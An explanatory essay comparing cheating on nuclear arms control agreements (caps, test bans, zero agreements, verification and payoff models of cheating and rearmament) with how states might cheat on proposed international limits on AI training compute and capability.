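# Cheating on Nuclear Disarmament and on AI Limits: How Far the Comparison Holds

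## Which agreements are being compared, and what counts as cheating on them?

In arms control agreements, states promise to hold fewer weapons than they could build, or to give up some weapon or activity altogether. The nuclear powers have made such promises since the 1960s. In the past few years researchers, and lately some AI companies, have proposed that states make similar agreements about artificial intelligence. These AI capability agreements would limit how capable AI systems may become, or how fast, usually by limiting computing or research. No such agreement exists yet.

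Whether an agreement to limit AI could last depends partly on cheating, which means secretly doing what an agreement forbids while remaining a party to it. Nuclear strategists have argued about cheating for decades, especially on a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which a state that hid a few might gain a great deal. Baker (2023) studied the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* because, even if states could agree on rules for AI, the rules might be unworkable if compliance is too hard to check.

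### Nuclear agreements, from caps to zero

A cap permits a weapon or activity up to a stated limit. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those on long-range missiles or at heavy bomber bases). The treaty did not count warheads in storage or short-range weapons, so a country could comply and still own several thousand more warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 warheads, and that China, which was never a party to New START, has more than 600.

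New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts that the US arsenal was still large enough, given China's build-up.

Some agreements eliminate one class of weapon and leave the rest. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both kept thousands of warheads on other systems.

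Test bans restrict an activity. A state under a test ban can keep its whole arsenal, but it loses the best way to find out whether a new design works. The 1963 treaty ended tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water for the states that joined it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers every nuclear explosion, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

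The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is unequal by design. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges them to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspection of their civilian nuclear programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the 2026 conference ended without an agreed document.

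A zero agreement would go furthest, by barring every state from holding nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have never concluded one. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, contains such a ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The goal still appears in official statements. Before meeting Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping repeated China's position that the world should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The three leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. Trump said that day that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him.

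How much a violation matters depends on the type of agreement. Ten hidden warheads would have added less than one per cent to the number New START allowed each side, but under an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons, they might be the only warheads in the world.

### Two kinds of verification

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are complying. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish two kinds of verification, which they think writers on AI tend to conflate.

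The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the first kind. Its inspectors work inside a state to establish that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian. The technical aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material before it can be made into a bomb. The agency sets that quantity at about the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that refuses inspections it has agreed to is in breach even if it has diverted no material.

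In the second kind, the parties to an arms treaty check whether each other's forces and activities match what they agreed. The methods vary with the treaty. INF verification was extremely intrusive. According to the forum post *if you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. The comprehensive test ban, at the other extreme, relies on a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions from a distance.

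Panda and McKeon observe that proposals for AI usually borrow the IAEA model and apply it to computing inside a country. An agreement between the United States and China would also need a second kind of verification, because each government would want to judge the other's conduct for itself. An agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons would need both kinds, to cover civilian material and former weapons programmes. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it, and they expect the same for AI.

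### What an AI capability agreement could limit

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers. In the first and usually longest stage, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

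All this takes compute, a word that covers both the specialised chips and the number of calculations done on them. For the first stage a common rule of thumb is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. An outsider who knows nothing about a model can estimate the number of calculations from the hardware used to train it. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days.

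That second route is the main reason proposals so often count compute. Capability has no agreed unit, whereas chips are physical objects that take up space and draw power. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says of military AI that computing leaves a measurable footprint, so monitors could track how much each country uses, much as they track nuclear material. Some laws already contain a compute threshold, which is a number of training calculations above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the count only approximates capability, because a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of calculations.

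An agreement could forbid training runs above such a threshold. Cheating would mean conducting a larger run in secret, or splitting it into pieces that each appear to fall below the threshold. States could instead limit the number or location of chips, in which case the typical violation would be an undeclared data centre.

Limits on research would be harder to write down. The most likely target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A laboratory could do this research on machines that the agreement permits. The forum post on verification frames the whole problem as one in which each side may use its racks of computers for some purposes but not others.

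States could also try to limit the pace of AI improvement. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the letter did not define the mechanism. Until someone does, nobody can say exactly what would count as a violation. For example, a company that kept its strongest model for internal use might be violating a limit on development but complying with a limit on release.

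Diplomacy has not yet reached any of these choices. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, with the next round due in November (Xinhua 2026, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no verification or enforcement.

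At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement concerns the use of AI in war and would leave both countries free to build systems of any capability. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI capability. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

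### Cheating, leaving and breaking out

Some actions that look like cheating fall outside the definition. India did not cheat on the NPT by building nuclear weapons, because it never joined the treaty. A state that openly withdraws from a treaty is not cheating either. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the United States openly withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. Open withdrawal warns the other parties, so the state loses the advantage that a cheater gets from secrecy.

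Breakout is a fast move, open or secret, from compliance to a forbidden capability. A country with a large civilian enrichment industry can obey every rule, and inspectors can correctly report full compliance, until the day it begins making bomb material. The AI equivalent might be a country that uses a permitted stock of chips for permitted work, then switches all of them to a forbidden training run.

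It is harder to identify who is cheating on an AI agreement because private companies build most advanced AI systems, whereas governments build nuclear warheads. If a company exceeded a compute threshold, other parties would find it hard to tell whether its government was unaware or an official was ignoring it. Perry World House lists private involvement among the factors that could make agreements on emerging technology less certain. It also sees an advantage, since commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public and so are easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme.

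### Two games

Game theorists use small payoff tables to describe the decision to cheat. Suppose that countries A and B have signed an agreement and each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, but their exact sizes are arbitrary.

The prisoner's dilemma grew out of work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950:

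| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both cheat and get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both complied. Proof that B is complying would not stop A from cheating, because A does best by cheating while B complies. For both to comply, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for detected cheating.

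The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and one may run off after a hare:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to comply if B complies (4 against 3) and to cheat if B cheats (2 against 1), so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will comply with probability *q*, complying is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average and cheating is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so complying is better when *q* is above one half.

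If complying alone would be a catastrophe for A, worth −10 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 92 per cent sure that B will comply before complying makes sense. Two countries that both want the agreement to hold could therefore still abandon it out of fear. In this game, good evidence of compliance can be enough by itself to keep them both complying.

Much of the disagreement about zero agreements, and about AI capability agreements, is over which table is closer to the truth. Official statements do not settle this. On 8 September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", which a player in either game could say. The Center for American Progress thought the remark could mean that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, as it would in a stag hunt, or that it might change nothing. Trump's line that "whoever wins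 AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, suggests the prisoner's dilemma, since a country that believed this would want to be ahead even if its rival kept its word.

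## Why would a state cheat on a ban on all nuclear weapons?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by cheating while its rival complies. Strategists who doubt that a ban on all nuclear weapons could last think the gain from cheating would be enormous, because a successful cheater would be the only nuclear power.

In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz asked what a nuclear country with sensible leaders would do if the world agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons. His answer was "cheat". Warheads are small and light enough for a van or a small boat to carry one across a border or into a harbour. He thought nobody could police a ban on them, so some countries would be tempted to break it, and that possibility would give every country a strong incentive to cheat. His argument rests partly on fear of other cheaters, but a state might be tempted even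 if it were certain that everyone else had complied.

Waltz did not see the same danger in reductions that stop short of zero. He believed that nuclear weapons had kept the major powers from fighting each other since 1945. In his view, this depended on each side having a second-strike force, meaning one that could survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as both sides keep such forces, arsenals can shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations. A cheater would gain almost nothing from a few extra warheads, since its rival could still retaliate.

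In the economist Thomas Schelling's account, a government might cheat out of caution. He observed in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought that only fear of a whistle-blower could put the success of hiding it in doubt. He concluded that a "responsible" government would make sure it had bomb material available for a crisis or a war, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

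He then asked what would happen if a major war seemed near and one state got working weapons before the others. Schelling wrote that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". The state might use them on the laboratories and material its enemy needed to build a bomb, and demand surrender while it kept building more. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to find and dismantle that capacity, or it might strike at the enemy's leadership. It would regard any of these as self-defence.

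### Sixteen warheads

In *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, compared the same violation under two agreements. If Russia had secretly deployed 1,566 strategic warheads under New START, it would have exceeded the cap of 1,550 by one per cent, and Ford doubted that this would gravely endanger the United States. Sixteen warheads would matter far more in a world where no other state had any. Even one might, he thought, if its owner could put it on a long-range missile and threaten any capital city. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, so sixteen would be a little over 0.1 per cent of that total.

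Ford was applying a test that American officials developed in the 1980s to judge whether verification was good enough. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union over the INF Treaty, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, as Secretary of State, later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

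Nitze's definition leaves room for some uncertainty, as long as undetected violations would not upset the military balance. An uncertainty of sixteen warheads is acceptable under a cap of 1,550 but not under a total ban. Ford added that the tolerable error depends on who is in danger. The United States might accept some doubt about a few hidden warheads, but a country as small as Israel might not, and a total ban would have to satisfy both.

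To hide sixteen warheads, a state needs much the same vault, guards, technicians and cover story whether its rivals have thousands of warheads or none. But its gain from cheating depends mostly on what the rivals have. The gain is close to nothing while they can retaliate. It rises once their arsenals are so small that a few hidden weapons could destroy most of them, and it is highest when they have no nuclear weapons.

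### The condition for cheating

A short formula makes the comparison easier to examine. Suppose that a state is deciding whether to keep a secret stock of nuclear weapons, and that four quantities matter to it:

- *G*, the gain from cheating: what the weapons are worth to the state if it gets them before others can respond.
- *c*, the cost of possession: what it costs to build, keep and guard them.
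- *L*, the loss if caught: the harm the state suffers from other countries' response.
- *p*, the probability of detection in time, meaning early enough for others to prevent the gain.

The state pays *c* whatever happens. With probability *p*, others discover the weapons in time, so it gains nothing and suffers *L*. With probability 1 − *p*, it gets *G*. If complying counts as zero, cheating pays on average when

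(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *c* > 0.

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *G* − *c* > *p*(*G* + *L*). Cheating therefore pays only while *p* is below

*p*\* = (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*).

This is the break-even detection probability. The higher it is, the better inspectors and intelligence agencies have to be before a calculating government prefers to comply.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. Their units are arbitrary, and multiplying *G*, *c* and *L* by the same amount would leave *p*\* unchanged.

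| | *G* | *c* | *L* | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cap | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1/12, about 8% |
| Zero agreement | 100 | 1 | 10 | 99/110, or 90% |

Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time. Under the high cap, cheating yields 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 on average, so the state complies. Under the zero agreement, it yields 50 − 5 − 1 = 44, so the same inspections no longer deter the state from cheating.

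Raising the cost of possession discourages cheating under the cap but hardly does so under the zero agreement. If *c* doubles to 2, the weapons cost as much as they are worth under the cap, so a state gains nothing by cheating even with no inspection. Under the zero agreement, the same change lowers *p*\* only from 90 to 89 per cent. Punishment has more effect, but to bring *p*\* back down to 8 per cent by punishment alone, *L* would have to rise from 10 to nearly 1,100.

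### What a small arsenal has cost

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1989, and made parts for a seventh. It had not yet joined the NPT, so it was not cheating, but its programme shows what a small hidden arsenal can cost. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the weapons programme cost 20 to 25 million rand a year to run at the end (roughly $6 million to $7 million at mid-1990s exchange rates). A new complex and improvements to the old building cost another 36 million rand, about $10 million. The staff grew from about 100 to 300, of whom about half worked directly on weapons. The whole programme took a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

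The running costs do not include the plant that enriched the uranium, and getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. But a former nuclear power that kept back a few finished warheads would have paid for the plant long ago.

North Korea's arsenal is larger and much more expensive. *Premeditated* (2026), an annual report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the country spent $656 million on nuclear weapons in 2025, about 6 per cent of its military budget. According to the news agency Bernama (2026), ICAN estimates that it has 60 warheads. North Korea is also developing intercontinental missiles, which a state hiding a few bombs could do without. Yet it can fund even this programme with the smallest military budget of the nine nuclear-armed states. The United States spent $69.2 billion on its nuclear forces in 2025.

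These figures support the assumption that *c* is small, at least for a state that already has the material and the skills. The expense alone is unlikely to stop such a state from cheating.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats cheating as a single choice by a government that is sure what it wants, but real governments deal with each other for decades. If discovery would end the agreement, a cheater risks losing all the future years in which the agreement would have kept it safe from nuclear attack. One can add those years to *L*, but then *L* is larger for a patient government than for one that expects an invasion next month.

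Reputation also makes cheating less attractive than the formula implies. Other countries might refuse to trade or sign other agreements with an exposed cheater, even if they found the weapons too late to prevent the gain. The formula includes no penalty for such a late discovery. It also uses an average, which doesn't capture attitudes to risk. Some leaders would refuse a one-in-ten chance of ruin however large the possible gain, and others might take it gladly.

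Governments also disagree internally, and they change. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s wanted nuclear weapons because they feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and expected no outside help. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ended the programme. Cuban troops were by then leaving Angola, and the weapons were an obstacle to South Africa's return to the international community. In the formula, *G* had fallen and the drawbacks of keeping the weapons had grown. Each new leader could destroy or reveal a secret stock. Politics could also lead a state back towards nuclear weapons. Schelling wondered whether a party could campaign for leaving a zero agreement, and how other nations would respond.

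### Could a handful of weapons win anything?

The 90 per cent figure follows from setting *G* at 100, which critics of Waltz and Schelling think is far too high. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bollfrass (2009) rejected the idea that a state could rule the world with a handful of nuclear weapons. He drew on the writer Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities has never won wars. In the American Civil War, the South fought on after losing Atlanta and Richmond, and gave up only once its armies were encircled and had no hope of winning. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but a small number of them would not be particularly effective at defeating armies.

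Later military planning supports his point about armies. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, a study of confrontations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, recounts that in 1990 US Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked about nuclear options against Iraqi forces. Seriously damaging a single Iraqi unit would reportedly have taken seventeen tactical weapons, one more than Ford's entire hidden stock.

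Bollfrass also argued that the major powers would already have accepted this reasoning, since otherwise they would never have agreed to disarm. This is less convincing, because states could have other reasons to sign. *Thinking About Global Zero* (O'Hanlon 2010) lists several that motivate supporters of abolition, including the risk that a weapon will be stolen and the unfairness of letting only some countries have them. A government could share both concerns and still think that being the only nuclear power would be extremely useful.

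### The record of nuclear threats

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help states to get their way. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and challengers without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in other cases. They still found no advantage for nuclear-armed challengers after allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors.

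Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this mainly to a lack of credibility. A state making threats often wants territory or hostages, which a nuclear weapon cannot seize and might destroy. A nuclear attack would also turn other states against the attacker. A state might accept these consequences to survive, but the side making the demands is rarely fighting for its survival.

Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger drew the opposite lesson from the same data in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014). They write that since 1945, coercive threats have succeeded at similar rates for nuclear states (10 of 49) and non-nuclear states (16 of 69). But nuclear states made such threats in about one of every 1,000 opportunities, and other states in about one of every 16,000. All 49 threats by nuclear states were against targets with fewer nuclear weapons or none. On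 this reading, having nuclear weapons makes a state more willing to attempt coercion.

Conventional power could explain much of that difference. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made 33 of the 49 threats, and all three could have threatened distant countries without nuclear weapons. The finding still shows why success rates alone cannot settle the question, since they don't measure whether having a bomb led states to make threats they would not otherwise have dared to make.

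Most of these episodes also had little to do with nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten, of which three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and China in 1969. They found no nuclear signal in 44 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. The low success rates therefore mostly describe conventional threats by countries that had nuclear weapons.

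Downes and Glaser also argue that hidden weapons might be more useful than known ones. In most crises, the target knows about the other side's arsenal from the start. Governments that fear it enough give way early, so those still resisting when a nuclear threat arrives tend to be the most determined. A target that did not know about the weapons has had no chance to give way early and must suddenly reconsider whether to go on. If the nuclear balance is heavily against it, it is more likely to concede.

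Japan in 1945 is the only identified case in which the arsenal itself had been unknown. It is hard to generalise from, because Japan was already losing the war, the Soviet Union attacked it three days after Hiroshima, and historians still dispute how much the atomic bombs contributed to its surrender. The United States had also used the weapon before it threatened to use more. A secret arsenal might be less of a surprise under a ban, since governments would have spent years suspecting each other of hiding something.

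### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it relied on an airlift to supply the city until Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949. It also did not attack the Soviet bomb programme, although Schelling's scenarios suggest that a sole nuclear power would.

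*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly* explains how a state without the bomb can challenge one that has it by keeping its aims limited, so that a nuclear attack would do the other side more harm than good. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and Moscow could put pressure on it without challenging American forces in western Germany. China killed American soldiers in Korea in 1950 without threatening the survival of the United States. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, thousands of miles from Britain, in 1982.

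The Berlin crisis is weaker evidence of failed coercion than it may seem. Downes and Glaser classify the American threat as deterrence because it was meant to prevent further Soviet action. The United States also had only about 50 bombs in 1948, faced a country with a huge army, and was not fighting for its own survival.

A cheater's monopoly under a ban could also be much shorter than the American one, which lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Schelling guessed that India, having already built weapons, might need a few weeks or less to produce new ones. Such a short monopoly would be less useful, but the cheater would have more reason to use it at once, before its rivals could rebuild.

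Later monopolies were only local, because other nuclear powers could intervene. For example, if Israel had used nuclear weapons against Egypt in 1973, the Soviet Union would probably have intervened. In a world without other nuclear weapons, a successful cheater's victim would have no nuclear-armed protector. The historical record therefore probably understates the value of a worldwide monopoly.

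### The trouble with a secret threat

A state that hides nuclear weapons cannot use them to coerce another state without revealing that it has cheated. Once it reveals this, other states can sanction it, attack it or begin to rearm. It may also have to prove that it is not bluffing, perhaps by exploding one of its few bombs.

South Africa shows how little a secret arsenal can achieve in ordinary disputes. In 1981 and 1985 it made six threats against neighbouring countries that supported African National Congress rebels. It had nuclear devices by then but neither confirmed nor denied this, and all six threats failed by Sechser and Fuhrmann's standard. Officials planned instead to reveal the weapons if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overwhelm the country. The government would first tell Western governments privately, in the hope that they would come to its aid. If that failed, it would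 announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground. Officials said that using them in war would have been like committing suicide.

That plan points to self-defence, the gain that best withstands the critics' objections. Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves accept that nuclear weapons can be credible for this purpose. A state about to lose a war for its existence has little to fear from diplomatic isolation, and a few bombs might persuade the invader to stop. Waltz thought that only nuclear weapons could dissuade the United States from imposing its will on others. O'Hanlon noted that Russia may feel a greater need for them than it did in the Cold War, because Western conventional forces are stronger. States with weak conventional forces would therefore be most tempted to cheat on a zero agreement. A country with the strongest army and no powerful neighbours might find that *G* hardly justified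 cheating.

Other countries could try to reduce even this gain. Ford suggested widespread defences against attack, or a system that let former nuclear powers rebuild quickly after a violation. O'Hanlon supported abolition only if states kept the legal right and practical ability to rebuild a modest arsenal in an emergency, and he wanted the United States to be able to do so within months. He thought missile defence at the time could at best stop one simple warhead from a predictable direction. Missile defence would also not stop a bomb carried in one of Waltz's vans.

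How far all this lowers *G* is a matter of judgement, and the formula can at least show how much difference it would make. With *c* at 1 and *L* at 10, as before:

| Gain from cheating (*G*) | Break-even detection probability (*p*\*) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 2 | 8% |

The evidence on coercion suggests that a *G* of 100 is too high for most states in most years. A state that expected to use its weapons only as a last resort, in an emergency, might put *G* at 10 or 20, because such an emergency might never come. To deter it, other states would still need a 45 to 63 per cent chance of finding the weapons in time. If the emergency did come, *G* could rise towards 100 within weeks.

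## Would states rearm because they feared that others were cheating?

A government with no wish to threaten anyone might still keep a few warheads because it cannot be sure that its rivals have destroyed theirs. Herman Kahn, one of the best-known strategists of the early Cold War, expected that under total disarmament some states would hide weapons or components "as a hedge against the other side doing so" (quoted in Ford 2010, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*). A state that trusted the others completely would have much less reason to cheat in this way.

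The stag hunt describes the problem. Suppose that countries A and B both prefer a world without nuclear weapons to any other outcome. A's payoffs might be as follows, and B's mirror them. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

| | B has disarmed | B has hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 10 | −50 |
| A hides a few weapons | 8 | 0 |

If B has disarmed, A wastes 2 by hiding weapons, because they cost money and someone might find them. If B has not disarmed, A is worse off by 50 for having kept its word. Call the waste *w* and the harm *h*. A should disarm only if its confidence that B has done the same is above

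*h* / (*h* + *w*) = 50/52, or about 96 per cent.

Both countries can fall short of this even if neither has done anything wrong. Suppose each government thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that its rival is ambitious and would cheat in any case. An ordinary government is then 97 per cent confident, so it disarms. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is nervous, perhaps because it runs a small country that a few bombs could destroy. For a nervous government *h* is 98, so it needs 98 per cent confidence. It has only 97, so it hides some weapons. An ordinary government can work this out, and it sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival has hidden weapons. Since 92 per cent confidence is too little, it hides some too. Both governments end up cheating, although the chance that each was ambitious was only 3 per cent.

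Schelling (1980) called a close relative of this problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to.

The test is harder to meet when more countries are involved. If all nine nuclear-armed states disarmed, and each thought the other eight were equally likely to cheat, independently of one another, an ordinary government would need to be more than 99.5 per cent sure that each one was complying to be 96 per cent sure that they all were.

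Bollfrass thinks this sort of reasoning exaggerates the danger. He argues that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that the world would never reach zero unless those two were already on much better terms. He may well be right about how a zero agreement would begin, but it would also have to last. Ford (2025) recalls in *Struggling with The Bomb* that Boris Yeltsin described the United States and the West as allies in 1992. Three decades later, Russia was invading Ukraine and making nuclear threats. Confidence that was high enough at signing could fall below the threshold without any new evidence of hidden warheads.

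### The race to rearm

Schelling first wrote about deterrence between disarmed countries in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it in his 2009 essay. He thought it was more useful to ask how many nuclear weapons a government could produce, and how soon, than whether it "has the bomb". Switzerland, he suggested, does not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Disarmament changes how many weapons a government could produce and how soon, but it cannot remove the ability to produce them. No nuclear weapons existed in 1939, and Schelling pointed out that one country invented, built and used them before the war was over.

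He therefore expected a disarmed world to contain a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild at very short notice. They would hold practice drills and keep secure emergency communications. Their intelligence agencies would make it a top priority to find out exactly where rivals could build weapons and how ready they were, and their armed forces would have plans to attack those places. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. If a major war seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to start building, and would start too. Waiting for proof would be too dangerous, because the first to finish could coerce or attack the rest.

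Strategists often compare this to the summer of 1914, when Germany believed that it had to strike before Russia finished mobilising. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), describes the railways and army reserves of that time as a machine that was hard to stop once started, and dangerous to stop. A country that paused halfway would have been exposed to any neighbour that carried on. Kahn had a similar fear about disarmament. According to Ford, Kahn thought that if an agreement collapsed with one side well ahead, that side might feel obliged to attack, as a kind of public service, to end the arms race before a new balance of terror could form.

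A race like this is more dangerous than the suspicion that precedes it. In peacetime, a nervous government can hide a few warheads and do nothing more, or wait for better evidence. Once a race is under way, waiting is risky, and a rival cannot easily tell whether a state is rebuilding to defend itself or preparing to attack.

Bollfrass accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but expects each to weigh the costs before using it. He does not think the urge to strike first would be irresistible. This is a fair objection to Schelling's more sweeping sentences, but it leaves open whether a government already losing a war would decide that rearming was worth the costs.

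Schelling's comparison with the world of 2009 holds up less well today. He preferred to keep some weapons partly because relations among the recognised nuclear powers were quiet then and he saw no sign of an arms race between them. Since then, China has been building up its arsenal quickly, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces has expired.

### Rebuilding as a deterrent

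The opposing proposal also starts from the fact that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb. It relies on reconstitution, which means rebuilding nuclear weapons after disarmament from retained knowledge, materials and factories. Supporters think this could sustain an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, because a state that rearmed would soon face others that had rearmed too.

An early version of the idea appears in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a committee reporting to Dean Acheson, then US Under Secretary of State, produced in March 1946. The committee concluded that a ban policed by inspectors offered no prospect of adequate security as long as rival nations ran the dangerous work themselves. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and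 run every plant that could make bomb material. Any nation's own uranium mine or plant of that kind would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives.

The plants would still have to be in some country, and the Authority could not defend them against that country's army. The committee therefore proposed spreading them among nations. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. It would also be a clear warning of warlike intent. The committee observed that while all the important plants were in the United States, a country that feared the Americans could only trust their peaceful intentions or insure itself with a secret programme of its own.

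The plan would have taken years to put into effect, and the balance would have been far from equal during that time. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have plants on its soil. This could hardly have reassured anyone in Moscow. The United States presented a version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union, which was already racing to build its own bomb, rejected it.

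Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, based his proposal for a zero agreement on reconstitution in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government to enforce the ban. His agreement would allow and regulate considerable preparations for making weapons, and would hold each country at a defined state of readiness. In his words, quoted by Ford, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". A state that rearmed would bring back the balance of terror and gain nothing. Schell also wanted defences against nuclear attack, which countries could test and deploy openly, while a cheater would have only a few secret, untested weapons.

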